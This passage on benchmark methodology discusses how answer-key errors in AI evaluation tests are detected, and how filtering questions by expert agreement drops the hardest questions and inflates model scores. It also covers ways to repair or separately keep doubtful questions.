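Rechecking only a model's apparent failures can raise its score but never lower it. It also misses any question where the model made the same mistake as the question's author. A shared mistake is less likely in TheoPhysEval than in a multiple-choice test, because the answers are mostly long numbers that no one would reach by luck. An expert and a model could still get the same wrong number if both relied on a faulty formula in a published paper.

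A group of models can help find wrong keys in ordinary exams too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the 25 keys in a high-school exam were wrong. Other questions that nearly every model failed were just difficult, or required a picture or another question that the models didn't have. Widespread failure is therefore a good reason to recheck a key, but not enough to overrule it.

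### What agreement filters throw away

Zhai and colleagues defend leaving out doubtful questions by arguing that a faulty question distorts comparisons between models, while losing a sound one only makes the test smaller. The second claim would be true if the sound questions lost were a random selection, but a filter based on agreement is most likely to remove the hardest ones.

Suppose a test starts with 200 sound questions, and experts have a 90% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 40% chance on each of the other 100. If the test keeps only the questions that two experts both answer correctly, about 81 of the easier questions and 16 of the harder ones will remain. A model that gets 95% of the easier questions and 50% of the harder ones right would score 72.5% on the full test but about 88% on the filtered one. GPQA Diamond's questions are probably easier for experts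 than many of the GPQA questions it leaves out, although its reputation as the hardest part of GPQA is fair for non-experts.

In Phan and colleagues' audit of biology, chemistry and health questions, the 18% disagreement rate came from a process with several reviewers. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%. Dropping every question with a dissenter would therefore have removed seven more questions in every 100 than the fuller review flagged. Some of those seven may be faulty, but others may be sound questions that one expert got wrong.

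Excluding questions with uncertain answers can also shift a test towards subjects where answers are easier to verify. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers couldn't decide whether the answer was right for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at the first stage. They could usually decide in mathematics and biology.

The test leaves out, in the same way, questions that divide experts because no one yet knows the answer. A model could therefore get a nearly perfect score and still answer such questions confidently.

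Repairing questions avoids some of this loss. Dropping all 30 faulty questions from CMT-Benchmark would have left only 20, whereas repairing them left 49. When a repair isn't possible, researchers can keep the question in a separate group, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689 uncertain ones, recording why it is in doubt and what kind of expert might resolve it. They can also ask the experts on each side to show their working, as the annotators of sentence pairs did when they gave reasons for their labels. In a calculation, a second expert can then look for the step where the two solutions diverge.
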